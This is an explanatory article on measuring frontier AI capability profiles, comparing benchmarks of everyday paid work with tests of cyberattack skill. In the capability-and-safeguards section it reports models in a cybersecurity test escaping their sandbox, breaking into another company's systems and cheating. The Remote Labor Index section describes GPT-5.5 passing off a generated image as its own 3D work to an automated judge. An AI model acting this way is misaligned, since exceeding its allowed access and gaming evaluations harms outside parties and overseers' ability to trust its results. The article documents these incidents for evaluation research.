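# Is Frontier AI Better at Everyday Tasks or at Risky Ones? How Capability Profiles Are Measured

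## The question and what is being compared

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of other developers build them. The same model that drafts a customer's email can also write software, explain a chemistry paper or look for weaknesses in a computer network. When developers release a new model, they usually publish test results for ordinary work and, separately, for risky domains, where skill could help someone cause serious harm. The main ones are cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and large-scale persuasion. A capability profile lists a model's scores by domain instead of averaging them into one number. Researchers and policymakers use these profiles to find out whether frontier models are better at everyday tasks or at risky ones, which are improving faster, and whether the gains in risky domains exceed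 the models' general improvement.

### Three meanings of "better at"

Essay scores and hacking scores are on different scales, so you can't compare them directly. To say that a model is better at hacking than at office work, you first have to compare each skill with a reference point, and the answer depends on which one you choose.

Models are often compared with people. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test, and most readers take "better" to mean that a model beats that score. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that models had passed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introductory guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

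Other comparisons are between models. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) mentions Chatbot Arena, where people see two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A model can win there without writing as well as a competent person.

"Better at" can also mean "improving faster at", which compares a model with earlier ones. The AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, as CSIS notes. A skill can grow that quickly and still be weak if it started from a very low level.

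The answer can change with the comparison, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test of office tasks and 40% on a test of hacking. Skilled office workers score 70% on the office test and professional hackers score 65% on the hacking test, so compared with people, the model is better at office work. Its best rival scores 82% and 25%, so compared with that rival, the model is better at hacking. If the developer's previous model scored 78% and 10%, the new model has also improved more at hacking, though it is still well below the professionals. If the hacking test were given to computer science students instead of professional hackers, the comparison with people might also favor hacking.

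*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, gave a name to the unevenness of models' abilities by human standards. In its experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic work, some of them with help from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work much higher. On one further task, chosen to be just beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those working alone. The paper called the limit of the model's abilities "jagged" because tasks that seemed similarly difficult to people fell on both sides of it. The experiment measured people working with a model rather than the model alone, and GPT-4 is long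 out of date, but the term is still used. Jaggedness now means how unevenly a model's abilities are spread compared with people's, and some researchers have tried to express it as an index.

### What people use AI for

There is good evidence about which everyday tasks people ask AI to do. OpenAI automatically classifies one million messages a month from adults' individual ChatGPT accounts and publishes each topic's share. The latest edition, dated October 26, 2026, covers data through September. The table lists the main topics, with figures from Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026).

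| Type of request | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing (including editing, translation and summaries) | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information (facts, products, recipes) | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

The share of messages that concern work fell over the same period from 51.6% to 32.2%. Clubic's *Ce que les Français demandent vraiment à ChatGPT au travail* (2026) reports that writing is still the most common use at work, at 32.6% of work messages worldwide. In the 2025 study, Chatterji and colleagues found that about two-thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or otherwise rework text the user had supplied, so a test that asks a model to write an essay from scratch would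 miss most of the writing help people want. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to want a finished output at work as outside it, where they mostly want an answer.

Work requests are also becoming more varied. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts them into 165 activities, from preparing teaching materials to analysing business data. Search Engine Journal reports that, across the 74 countries with complete data, the ten most common activities averaged 51.1% of each country's classified work messages in the third quarter of 2026, down from 56.0% at the start of 2025. A short list of tests will not cover the remaining activities, which make up nearly half of these messages on average.

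These shares probably underrepresent business and technical use, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), because the sample leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The drop in programming may partly reflect programmers moving to dedicated tools. OpenAI's publications also differ from each other for unexplained reasons. The 2025 study put seeking information at 24% of use in mid-2025, while the newer series puts it at 18.3% for June of that year, although Search Engine Journal pointed out that both rely on the same classifier instructions. Differences of two or three points between categories are too small to support conclusions.

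People use Anthropic's model Claude differently. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by the main thing Claude produced. Explanations accounted for 17% of conversations, documents and reports for 15%, guidance for 11%, and code and other technical work for about a sixth. In work conversations, documents and reports were the most common output (20%), ahead of explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%). Personal conversations mostly produced explanations and recommendations, and made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends.

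Those figures cover Claude's chat window and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but not Claude Code, where much of the programming happens. In the March edition (Anthropic, 2026), which was based on a week in February, coding was the top use at 35%, as The Decoder reported. The gap between 35% and a sixth is probably due to what each edition counted, since a question about a bug can easily end in an explanation instead of code. ChatGPT is a better guide to how the average person uses AI, because Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that it drew more than ten times as many visitors as Claude in April 2025.

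On this evidence, everyday tasks are writing, finding information, practical advice, office work, routine computer use and ordinary programming. Programming is included because of how people use Claude and Codex, and would barely qualify on consumer ChatGPT use alone. None of the usage shares measure quality, which requires tests. As Clubic remarks, a request to correct a document does not prove that the correction succeeded.

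### What counts as risky

The working list of risky domains comes from the safety policies in which developers commit to watching for certain skills. It isn't based on frequency of use, because a single request could matter more than a million requests for recipes. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research itself. Developers disagree about persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its tracked categories in that version, while Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework a few months later. Persuasion is still worth considering for a practical reason. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026), Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 treats influence operations as one of seven categories of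 harm, alongside cyber operations and biological misuse.

Safety policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of risky skill, set in advance, at which the developer must strengthen its protections. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High roughly when it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. At Critical, safeguards must already be in place during development. The thresholds describe effects in the world, not test scores, so someone at the company has to judge whether the scores show that a model has reached one.

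CSIS uses the image of a gate and a ladder to explain when a skill becomes dangerous. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The actor climbs towards it on a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials, equipment and access, and AI can add some of the missing rungs. A model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges, so it might bring a well-equipped laboratory to the gate and leave a novice far below it. On this view, an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm.

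In a case from August 2026, researchers used specialised AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. This took expert staff, computational filtering, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, and CSIS concludes that the result provides little evidence about what a novice could do.

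### One skill, two uses

Everyday skills and risky skills overlap because many are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

Programming is the clearest case of overlap between everyday and risky tasks. To fix a bug, a model reads unfamiliar code, follows the data through it, finds the fault and writes an input that triggers it. To attack the same program, it takes the same steps and then exploits the fault. CSIS reports that AI systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, produced 11 patches and found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software, a step an attacker would also have to take.

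In biology, a student whose cell culture keeps dying may ask a model what went wrong. The answer draws on knowledge of contamination, temperature, timing and reagents, and much of that knowledge would also help someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. In persuasion, the everyday and harmful skills overlap almost completely. Writing marketing copy is an ordinary office task (Anthropic classed 80% of the Claude conversations that produced it as work), and a model that can adapt a sales message to an audience can adapt propaganda to one. The propagandist still needs a way to reach an audience, which the model's writing cannot provide.

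The same skill can serve both everyday and risky tasks, which usually differ only at a late step, such as writing the exploit, choosing the organism, or deciding what a message is for. A test of hacking is therefore largely a test of programming. When a model's scores on both rise together, the hacking score alone doesn't show whether the model has improved at anything specific to hacking.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

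Public discussion often confuses capability, propensity and safeguards. Capability is what a model can do. Propensity is what it tends to do when several actions are possible. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and access limits that determine what it is allowed to do.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, involved capability, propensity and safeguards. OpenAI said that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The break-in required capability, and it happened because of the models' propensity, since the operators had not intended them to attack anyone outside the test. The isolated environment was a safeguard, and it failed. CSIS notes that capability and harmful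 propensity can occur separately. A model may use its skill to obediently help a criminal, or it may break rules without being able to do much damage.

A model that refuses every request in a hacking test scores zero because of its safeguards, even if it has the skills being tested. Developers and government testers therefore often test versions with some safeguards switched off. Models seldom refuse everyday requests, so a comparison that used only the public product would tend to understate risky skills while measuring everyday ones about right.

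### Why risky domains get more tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Chatterji and colleagues describe the classic kind as "batteries of questions with known answers". Newer ones test whether a model can finish a job on a computer. The score is usually the share of tasks solved, and it applies only to the test conditions, because performance varies a good deal with the prompt, tools and time that testers give the model.

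Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, and their safety policies lead them to publish more about risky skills. A developer that has promised to watch for cyberattack and biological skills has to test each new frontier model for them, and it typically reports the results in the system card, the document that accompanies a release. Developers make no comparable promise about meal plans, letters to a landlord or tidying a spreadsheet. Programming still gets plenty of tests because customers pay for it. So does some office work, but grading a report takes an experienced reader, whereas software can score a hacking test by checking whether the model has retrieved a hidden file.

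As a result, risky skills are measured more thoroughly than everyday ones. Practical guidance is the largest use of consumer ChatGPT, but no safety policy requires anyone to measure how good that guidance is. A rarely requested skill, such as exploiting a software flaw, may have several dedicated benchmarks. A system card that covers cyberattacks at length but not household advice therefore isn't evidence that the model is better at cyberattacks. Tests of paid work, which developers have a commercial reason to run, provide better evidence of everyday ability.

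## Measuring everyday and paid work

Anyone who builds a test of work has to decide where the tasks come from, who judges the results, whether unfinished work earns credit, and whether one mistake fails the whole task. These decisions can change the same model's score by tens of percentage points. On one test of computer use, the best model of June 2026 scored 54.8% with credit for partly finished tasks and 20.6% without it.

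Scores can differ even more between tests. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI systems' work with that of paid professionals. In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

### GDPval: is the work as good as a professional's?

OpenAI created GDPval to measure how well models do a broad range of office work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) explain that they began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within those sectors they picked the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work, 44 in all. People in these occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to turn a price list into a quote for a client, following World Health Organization standards that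 the manager must look up. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

Other professionals from the same occupation grade the work. A grader reads the request, opens the reference files and ranks unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison takes more than an hour. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the grader prefers its work to the professional's or rates the two as equal. Graders can sometimes tell which model produced a piece of work, because some models have recognisable habits, such as Grok occasionally referring to itself by name.

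The best model in the 2025 study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review published by the research group Epoch AI. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 therefore lost to the professionals more often than it beat them. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons outright and tied 14%, so it was clearly ahead of the professionals on these tasks.

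How ties are counted also affects the gap between models. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting won 50% and tied 21%. It trails GPT-5.2 Pro by three points if ties count as wins and by ten if only outright wins count.

Newer models have since replaced both, and GDPval is approaching saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer tells them apart. Brand and Burnham considered it closer to saturation than the other tests of paid work they reviewed. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the method has no upper limit, because testers could replace the human professional's work with a strong model's and keep comparing. Testers could then still rank models, but the scores would no longer show how models compare with people. The testing company Artificial Analysis already runs a version like this, in which one model judges other models' work head to head, without any human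 work.

GDPval's tasks are also more self-contained than real work. Each request contains everything the model needs, and the model gets one attempt with no chance to ask questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, performance fell. Some tasks have become easier with time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of them, such as analysing the energy market for the first half of 2025, assume a date that has now passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

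The score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, effort and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling the model to check its files by viewing them as images. The prompt eliminated the squares and raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

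### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from paid freelance work. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought past projects from freelancers, mostly on the platform Upwork, and kept 240. Each project consists of the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the finished work. One brief calls for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, and another for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average, but half took less than 11.5 hours.

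Three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned job. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, which is high for a judgement of this kind. Agreement was probably easier because so much of the work was plainly bad.

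In late 2025 the best agent (a model equipped to carry out work in many steps by itself) was Manus, which succeeded on 2.5% of the 240 projects, or about six. Across all agents, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the results, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One video was 8 seconds long instead of 8 minutes, and in some architectural projects the house looked different from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

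Accept-or-reject grading can't show improvement in work that is still unacceptable, so Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare pairs of AI results and choose the one closer to completion. Newer models generally did better than older ones in these comparisons, even though nearly all of their work was still rejected.

The acceptance rate has since risen quickly. About eight months after the launch, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. By October 2026, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced acceptable work about a fifth of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*.

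Better testing accounts for some of this rise. Brand and Burnham point out that the earliest agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts until the first had fixed them. Extra time and software alone were not enough, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an early round of such improvements. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence of progress in the models, because the Center tested them in much the same way, but Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project against $50 for the others, to allow for its higher prices.

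### Why the two scores are so far apart

Brand and Burnham compare GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with a third test of paid work, APEX-Agents, built by the company Mercor. The table draws on their comparison.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D |
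| Origin of tasks | Written by professionals | Written by professionals, then made harder | Projects freelancers had already sold |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | Human experts | A model with a list of criteria | Human evaluators |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Later results suggest that project length does not explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, although Brand and Burnham give it as one reason. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, models did no worse on the long projects than on the short ones. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three tests, yet its best score was less than half of GDPval's. Its makers had refined the tasks to be hard for models and added irrelevant files.

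The kind of work probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks call for a document, spreadsheet or email, which models handle well. Most Remote Labor Index projects call for visual or audio work, which models are worse at producing and checking. Mazeika and colleagues widened this difference by leaving out work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, including programming for the back end, the part of a website or app that users don't see. Models are good at programming, so leaving it out probably lowered their scores.

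The work was also harder because the agents had to use less capable alternatives to Photoshop, which doesn't run on the Linux desktop they used.

Neither test samples paid work at random. GDPval leans towards the writing and research that models do best, while the Remote Labor Index leans towards media production, which they do badly. GDPval is the better guide to everyday ability because people ask ChatGPT for writing and information far more often than for images and other media. However, its 74% figure is optimistic because its tasks come with clear instructions.

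### Credit for unfinished work

A model can get nearly every step of a computer task right and still not produce a usable result. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests agents on 108 tasks in a realistic desktop environment with working copies of email, banking and other websites. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, and tracking down the order in an email account and a bank account. It also has to respond to a message that arrives halfway through, notice an inconsistency, and ask the user about it before submitting. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

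Every task has checkpoints, 27 on average, and software tests most of them by inspecting the files and websites the agent leaves behind. There are two ways to turn the checkpoints into a score. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study that uses the same test, gives the formulas. If $s_i$ is the score on task $i$, from 0 to 1, and there are $N$ tasks, then

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{Whole-task} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}.$$

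The partial score is the average of the task scores. The whole-task score counts only tasks with full marks, because the term in the second sum is 1 for a perfect task and 0 for any other. An agent that earned 90% of the points on every task would have a partial score of 90 and a whole-task score of 0.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in June 2026, had a whole-task score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. Which score is more informative depends on the task. An unsubmitted expense claim is of little use, but a nearly finished report could save its reader hours. XLANG Lab treat the whole-task score as the main one. They found that agents usually clicked and typed correctly but forgot a stated requirement, missed a message, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check the result. On the longest tasks, the whole-task score fell towards zero while partial scores stayed high.

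The same model looks much more capable on short tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the original OSWorld test, whose tasks take people about two minutes. That result alone could reasonably suggest that models had mastered routine computer use.

Later results on OSWorld 2.0 aren't always comparable, because research groups don't all run the same test. *RSIAgent* reports on 82 tasks that work offline instead of all 108. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets its agent use typed commands as well as a mouse and keyboard, while the main official results mostly rely on mouse and keyboard alone. A higher score in either paper would not by itself show that a model had improved since June.

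### Everyday requests and all-or-nothing grading

OSWorld 2.0 includes a good deal of specialist work in science, engineering and creative software. *ShellBench*, a newer benchmark by Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), tests everyday requests more directly. They grouped more than 10 million requests that people had made to personal AI assistants and built 100 tasks from the largest groups. The tasks include choosing a restaurant, answering a clinic about an appointment and sorting out freight charges. The median task comes with 188 files, and some include outdated records or phishing emails.

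The researchers tested 12 models in November 2026, nearly all of them in five harnesses, the programs through which a model reads files and takes actions. The three best models passed between 61.4% and 62.5% of attempts, with GPT-6 Astra first. The average across all combinations of model and harness was 44.4%. Some of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the harnesses. This is unlikely to have affected the ranking of models much, because average scores differed little between harnesses.

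For 90 of the tasks, a judge checks each attempt against five to 13 criteria, and the attempt passes only if it meets all of them. One task asks for a restaurant that four friends can reach and afford, and where all of them can eat, along with the names of the files used to make the decision. Of 531 attempts, 522 picked the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because they didn't name the required files. The user had asked for the files, so this was a real omission, but it received the same mark as choosing a restaurant that was closed that evening.

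Koc and colleagues then rescored the attempts without the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information. The score of the best model, GPT-6 Astra, rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, and that of the weakest, GPT-6 Luna, rose from 18.8% to 38.4%. The gap between them shrank from 44 points to 36. Those criteria had lowered every model's score, but they had lowered the weaker models' scores more.

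A model that can complete a task may not do so reliably. When a model tried the same task three times in the same set-up, it succeeded at least once in 61.2% of cases and all three times in only 28.2%. The first figure is useful for a user who can recognise a good answer and try again, but the second is a better guide for someone who hands over a task and doesn't check the result.

A model's score can depend as much on its effort setting and harness as on how the test is graded. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 29.8% at its lowest effort and 48.9% at its highest. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 64.7% in one harness and 53.2% in another. Two developers' published scores could easily differ by this much because of how each ran the test.

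Koc and colleagues also report that 15.7% of all attempts failed at least one safety criterion, compared with 9.4% to 12.2% for the three leading models. "Safety" here means handling ordinary tasks carefully, not skill in risky domains. In the freight task, 40.3% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, which could cost the user money. Other failures were omissions. The criterion that models failed most often in the public part of the test required a plan for a child's school pickup, so an answer that never mentioned the pickup failed. The 15.7% figure therefore overstates how often models did something harmful, and the study has no measure of how serious the failures were.

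### Who judges

Human grading is slow and expensive, so testers would like to automate it. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to imitate the expert graders. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. With a gap that small, the automated grader seems like a good substitute, though a grader that works on one generation of models can fail on the next.

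The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it on four earlier agents until its acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where humans accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where humans accepted 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted it instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help show which model is ahead, but not how good any of them is.

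On ShellBench, the error is probably in the opposite direction. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is also one of the models tested. When people rechecked a sample of its decisions on single criteria, they confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. An attempt must pass every criterion, so one mistaken fail is enough to fail a good attempt, and the published pass rates may be somewhat too low. Koc and colleagues did not have people grade whole attempts, which would have shown how far off the rates are.

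### Easy for people, hard for models

The length of a task is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model got 50.1% right and people about 90%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), a study of how models read clocks, gauges and other instruments, found that many models tended to answer "10:10" whatever the clock showed, which may explain some of the ClockBench errors. Advertisements usually show clocks set to that time, so the models had probably seen it far more often than any other.

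Although few people ask a chatbot to read a clock, the result is a reason not to infer everyday skills from professional ones. The Center for AI Safety found similar unevenness in freelance work. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or try out a real-time game.

### From test scores to finished work

A high score shows that a model can produce good work under test conditions, but not that workplaces using it will finish more. The best evidence on this comes from programming, where researchers can count both activity and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

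Older studies show a similar pattern, with gains on single tasks shrinking at the level of the organisation. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, traces the widely repeated claim that AI makes programmers 55% faster to an experiment in which 95 developers wrote one small web server. GitHub, which sells the tool tested, ran the experiment. A later field experiment in three organisations found roughly half that gain. By 2024, most of the tens of thousands of developers in one survey expected AI to make them more productive, while their organisations were delivering software more slowly and less reliably. These studies predate today's agents, so the percentages are out of date.

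In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said AI tools had increased their productivity. Logs showed that the amount users of these tools typed rose by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. But more typing can mean more code to review and repair, and the logs don't measure how much of that code ended up in working software.

Someone still has to decide what to build, check the result and fit it into everything else. Brand and Burnham expect these jobs to take up more of people's time as models get better at the work in between. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that an expert could still save time and money by trying a model, reviewing its work and doing the task alone if the result isn't good enough. But their estimate applies to separate tasks, and the programming studies suggest that much of the saving on a task can disappear before the product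 is finished.

### Everyday activities the tests leave out

Practical guidance is the largest use of ChatGPT, but these tests barely measure it. ShellBench comes closest, with errands such as planning a trip around other appointments, but its judge looks only at the end result. A good exercise plan or explanation of fractions has to work for a particular person over days or weeks, and none of these tests checks whether it does. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring because it requires contact with the client.

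GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index all give the model one set of instructions and grade one result, so they don't test conversation. This matters because people often don't know exactly what they want until they have seen a first attempt. OSWorld 2.0 lets the agent ask questions, but a program with a limited set of facts answers them.

The tests also favour making new things over improving existing ones, although most writing requests to ChatGPT concern text the user has already written. Graders can compare two finished reports more easily than they can judge whether an edit kept the writer's intended meaning and tone, which only the writer may know.

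Tests of personal tasks in realistic surroundings are also rare. Koc and colleagues compared 27 tests and found that only their own and MyPCBench set personal tasks among a large, realistic collection of files. GDPval leaves out tasks that need personal information, specialist company software or communication with other people, so it excludes much of ordinary office work.

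## Measuring the ability to attack computer systems

Hacking tests are easy to grade automatically but hard to make realistic. Testers can't let a model attack a company's live network, so they build substitutes, from single puzzles to simulated networks of about 20 machines.

Much of the best public evidence concerns two models from spring 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave it only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could secure their own software. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public soon afterwards. Both have successors, but comparing them is still useful because they scored about the same on some tests, while Mythos Preview scored far higher on others.

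### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, a model examines a small program or website with a deliberate weakness and must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Software checks the answer. Cybench, a widely used set, has 40 puzzles from four competitions. The best of eight models from 2024 listed by Stanford AIMS Lab averaged about 26%. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve all 40.

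The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own set of 95 puzzles at four difficulty levels. The advanced ones cover skills such as taking compiled programs apart, attacking encryption and unpacking disguised malware. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. About a year later, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 71.4% of the expert-level puzzles, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

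The 2.8-point gap between the top two models is within the margin of error. It is also smaller than the difference between the two published figures for Mythos Preview, which AISI had first put at 73%. Both models scored well above GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, but the scores don't show which of the two was better.

Puzzles test one skill at a time. They also give the model information that an attacker wouldn't have, namely that the target has a weakness and that someone has already found a way to use it. A model that does well on them may still be unable to break into a real system, where most of what it examines will have no usable weakness.

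### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An attack on software usually takes two skills. Discovery means finding a flaw, a mistake in the code that someone could misuse. Exploitation means using a known flaw to do something the system is supposed to prevent, such as running the attacker's own code. A proof of concept is a step between the two, an input that shows the flaw is real, often by crashing the program. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept doesn't show that an attacker could use the flaw to do harm.

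Many older tests required a model only to crash a program. In CyberGym, for instance, a model reads the description of a past flaw and has to write an input that triggers a crash. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the model an input that already triggers the flaw and two hours to build a working exploit. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. To succeed, the model has to run unauthorized code and use it to read a secret flag. An AI judge then checks the record to see whether the model used the intended flaw rather than an easier one.

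Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks (17%), GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model succeeded on more than 15. Some of the flaws probably can't be exploited. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports an estimate by the benchmark's makers that 60–70% can. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

Mythos Preview's lead depends on what counts as a success. If any route to the flag counts, including flaws the models found themselves, the totals are 226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5. On the Linux kernel, which Wang and colleagues consider the hardest target, GPT-5.5 was ahead by 22 to 12. Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions, so the conditions weren't quite equal.

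Wang and colleagues obtained these results with the software's standard defences switched off, then reran the successful tasks with the defences on. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157, GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120 and GPT-5.4 on 3 of its 54, while the other models failed on all of theirs. The totals with the defences off are useful for comparing models, but they greatly overstate how often the exploits would work on a properly configured machine.

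A model can also score low for reasons other than lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 tasks, fewer than the 15 for the older Opus 4.6, largely because it often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was unusable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, even though the researchers had access without the usual filters. When they switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, it made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

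### How saturated tests hid a gap

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets in an attack, not only whether it succeeds. It uses 41 flaws in V8, with V8's standard defences left on. The model receives the patch that fixed the flaw, which shows it where to look. Software then checks for 16 achievements, grouped into five tiers. From lowest to highest, the tiers are running the flawed code, triggering the flaw, gaining limited control inside V8's sandbox (a walled-off area of memory meant to contain damage), gaining control beyond the sandbox, and taking over the program.

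Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of the 16 achievements and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 in runs with occasional automatic reminders to submit work or keep going, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Without the reminders, Mythos Preview scored 9.55, and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex program, scored 4.30. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 21 of the 41 flaws when Cheng and colleagues combined its runs with and without reminders. GPT-5.5 did so on two.

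The same two models had scored almost equally on AISI's expert puzzles. Lee and Brumley's results show how a test can miss a gap this large. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each tier on in runs without reminders.

| Tier reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 5 |
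| Some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Control beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

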